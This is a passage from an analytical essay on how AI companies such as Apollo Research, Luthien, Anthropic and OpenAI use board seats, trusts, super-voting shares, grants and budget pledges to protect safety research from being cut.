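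A company can also give up its PBC status. Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (2022) explains that Delaware lowered the shareholder vote needed to become a PBC in 2020. The code's PBC rules now set no special majority for leaving. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that PBC status lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to outsiders. Companies that want stronger protection have therefore tried to control who sits on the board.

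### Mission directors and founders' votes

Apollo Research has designated the third and sixth seats on its board as "mission seats". Their holders must be independent of the company and its funders, and have a special mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board has three seats so far. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would handle very powerful AI responsibly.

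On a board like this, one director speaks for the founders, one speaks for the investors, and the third is the mission director, who decides a vote only when the other two disagree. Suppose the investors' director wants to close a research team that no customer pays for. The mission director can save the team if the founders' director wants to keep it, but if the founders' director also votes to close it, the team closes whatever the mission director thinks.

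The protection changes as the board grows. The table applies if everyone votes, a tied motion fails, and the mission directors want to keep the team.

| Seats on the board | Mission directors | Votes needed to close the team | Allies needed to save it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 of the other 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 of the other 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 of the other 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 of the other 4 |

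A company that followed Apollo's plan would be most exposed with a five-seat board, which it could easily have if the lead investors in its next two funding rounds each asked for a seat. The wording of the motion also matters. If a board of six has to approve a budget that includes the research team, a tie counts against the researchers, so the two mission directors need two allies.

The vote may never happen, because managers can usually move researchers to other work without asking the board. Apollo's announcement mentions no veto for mission directors and doesn't explain who can remove them. Apollo is working on further safeguards. A rule against cutting the research budget without a mission director's consent would be much stronger than one vote in three. Until Apollo adds stronger protection, Kokotajlo's best threat is probably to resign in public, which would hurt a company whose customers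 need to trust it.

Luthien converted from a non-profit partly to join Seldon Lab, a startup programme that accepts only for-profit companies. Its charter authorises a director elected by an outside "Mission Guardian Entity", similar in spirit to Anthropic's trust. Luthien has put off the appointment and set no deadline. This lets it adapt the structure as it grows, but later investors could ask it to delete the provision before anyone has used it.

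For now, Luthien relies on its two founders, who have signed pledges to the mission and hold shares with seven votes each. If everyone else's shares have one vote, the founders keep a majority as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. If they had started with the whole company and each funding round had cut their stake by a fifth, they would keep control through nine rounds. In practice they would lose it sooner, because staff usually get shares too.

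Cooley GO's *Purpose Trusts and Super Voting Stock for Mission-Driven Companies*, a law firm's guide, recommends super voting stock as simpler and much cheaper than a trust. It warns that investors often resist such stock, and that using it rests on the assumption that founders are the best people to protect the mission. Conjecture's founders held a majority of the votes and still chose to drop most of their interpretability research.

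### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave trustees who can't profit from the company the right to choose most of its directors. Their Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that has no claim on profits and elects four of the seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and lets them choose the other three. The trustees appoint their own successors, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely.

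The trust has five seats. Zinner reports that one was vacant at the listing. A global health expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist held the other four. Mowshowitz thinks they look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If Anthropic cut an obscure line of alignment research, the trustees might not recognise what the company had lost.

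The trust's majority is also less secure than it sounds. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's candidate for one of the trust's four seats and let the staff vote instead, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without accusing them of misconduct. Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the committee, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. In a dispute between the founders and the trust, each side could therefore count on choosing three directors, and Anthropic's employees might decide who fills the seventh seat.

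For part of 2026, directors chosen by the trust were not a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four directors resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties. An earlier LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, had criticized the trust for being slow to replace two trustees who had left. Trustees can lose influence through unfilled vacancies even if no one is trying to take it from them.

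*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that even with a full board, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To save a research team, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them with people willing to overrule the chief executive. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he hadn't seen any explicit rule that management must let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. Decisions about a research budget seem even less likely to reach the board.

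Shareholders may also be able to change the trust. Under the original design, a large enough majority could amend it without the trustees' consent, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic hadn't shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The trust agreement was still unpublished in October 2026, so loops could only presume that it contained a way to dissolve the trust. If amendments depend on the general shareholder vote, outside investors now need the founders' support to change the trust, which protects it from those investors but not from the founders.

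No public dispute between the trustees and Anthropic's management has tested these arrangements. The closest comparison is OpenAI, whose non-profit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. The staff revolted, investors put heavy pressure on the board, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. A later review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so the case reveals little about how boards treat research. But it shows that directors with a clear legal right to act can still lose if the staff and investors oppose them. Anthropic's staff may also have a formal vote. Many joined for the company's safety mission, but they also have a financial interest in its success.

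### Sympathetic investors, donors and reserved budgets

Apollo says its investors, who include Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and Fifty Years, understand and support its mission. Such investors might wait longer for sales, or side with the founders when others want to cut research. But nobody can hold them to this unless it is in a contract, and venture funds owe returns to their own backers. These investors' influence also shrinks with each funding round, and new investors may want their own director. When Anthropic set up its trust, it also created a board seat for its latest and future investors.

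Fifty Years also backed Elicit, which has published almost no research on supervising reasoning since 2023. There is no sign that the fund discouraged this research, but a fund that backs science companies had little reason to object when Elicit turned to drug development. Founders should ask whether an investor cares about the neglected research or only about the company's broader purpose. Apollo's investors haven't yet had to choose publicly between research and returns.

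Donors can pay for research inside a company and attach conditions. Before Apollo converted, it received $2,178,700 for general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*, and could spend it on any of its work. The donations it expects to keep receiving for governance and some of its research are closer to grants for named research, although its announcement doesn't list the projects. The governance work has continued to expand, and *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced a Washington office and plans to study how people might hand over important decisions to AI.

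A donor can enforce a grant by paying in instalments and stopping payment if the research stops. But the grant may still not lead to any additional research. Suppose a company spends $3 million a year of its own money on interpretability, and a donor gives the team $2 million. If the company then cuts its own contribution to $1 million, the team has no more money than before, and the donor has in effect paid for $2 million of product work. The donor could prevent this by making the grant conditional on the company maintaining its own spending. Requiring publication would also keep the results available if the company failed.

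A company could instead reserve a fixed share of its revenue or staff for research. A share of revenue gives the least protection in the early years, when the research team is hardest to justify. The worked budget assumes that each researcher costs $1 million, so 10% of revenue would pay for two researchers at a company with $20 million in revenue and twenty at a company with $200 million. A share of staff protects the team from the start, but managers can meet the target by reclassifying product engineers as researchers.

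OpenAI made a prominent promise of this kind in July 2023, using computing power instead of revenue or staff. It said that over four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team doing this work, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. The pledge had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have given the team little for years without clearly breaking its word. The researchers could complain or leave, but they had no obvious way to enforce the pledge. If a startup put such a promise in its agreement with investors, the investors could enforce it, though they could also agree to waive it.

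### A non-profit beside the company

As a shareholder in Elicit, Ought may be able to sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance interests, which an ordinary donor cannot do. It has this right if it owns at least 2% of Elicit and Elicit is a Delaware company. Ought could also use money from its shares to fund the research that Elicit no longer publishes, but only if Elicit does well.

Apollo's product team can't use the money left in the company's old non-profit, so some research is protected until that money runs out. But under the arrangement Apollo announced, the non-profit has no say in how the company is run.

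OpenAI's non-profit has much more power over its company. Stokel-Walker reports that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. The Foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI set out these powers in a memorandum with California's attorney general, so both the attorney general and shareholders are watching the arrangement.

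But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, which should make it easier for him to oppose the company. It is still unknown how the committee would fare if Altman resisted it. Its special powers concern safety procedures and releases, so it could hold back a dangerous model but couldn't keep a team of theorists employed. The Foundation could keep them employed more simply by paying them itself.
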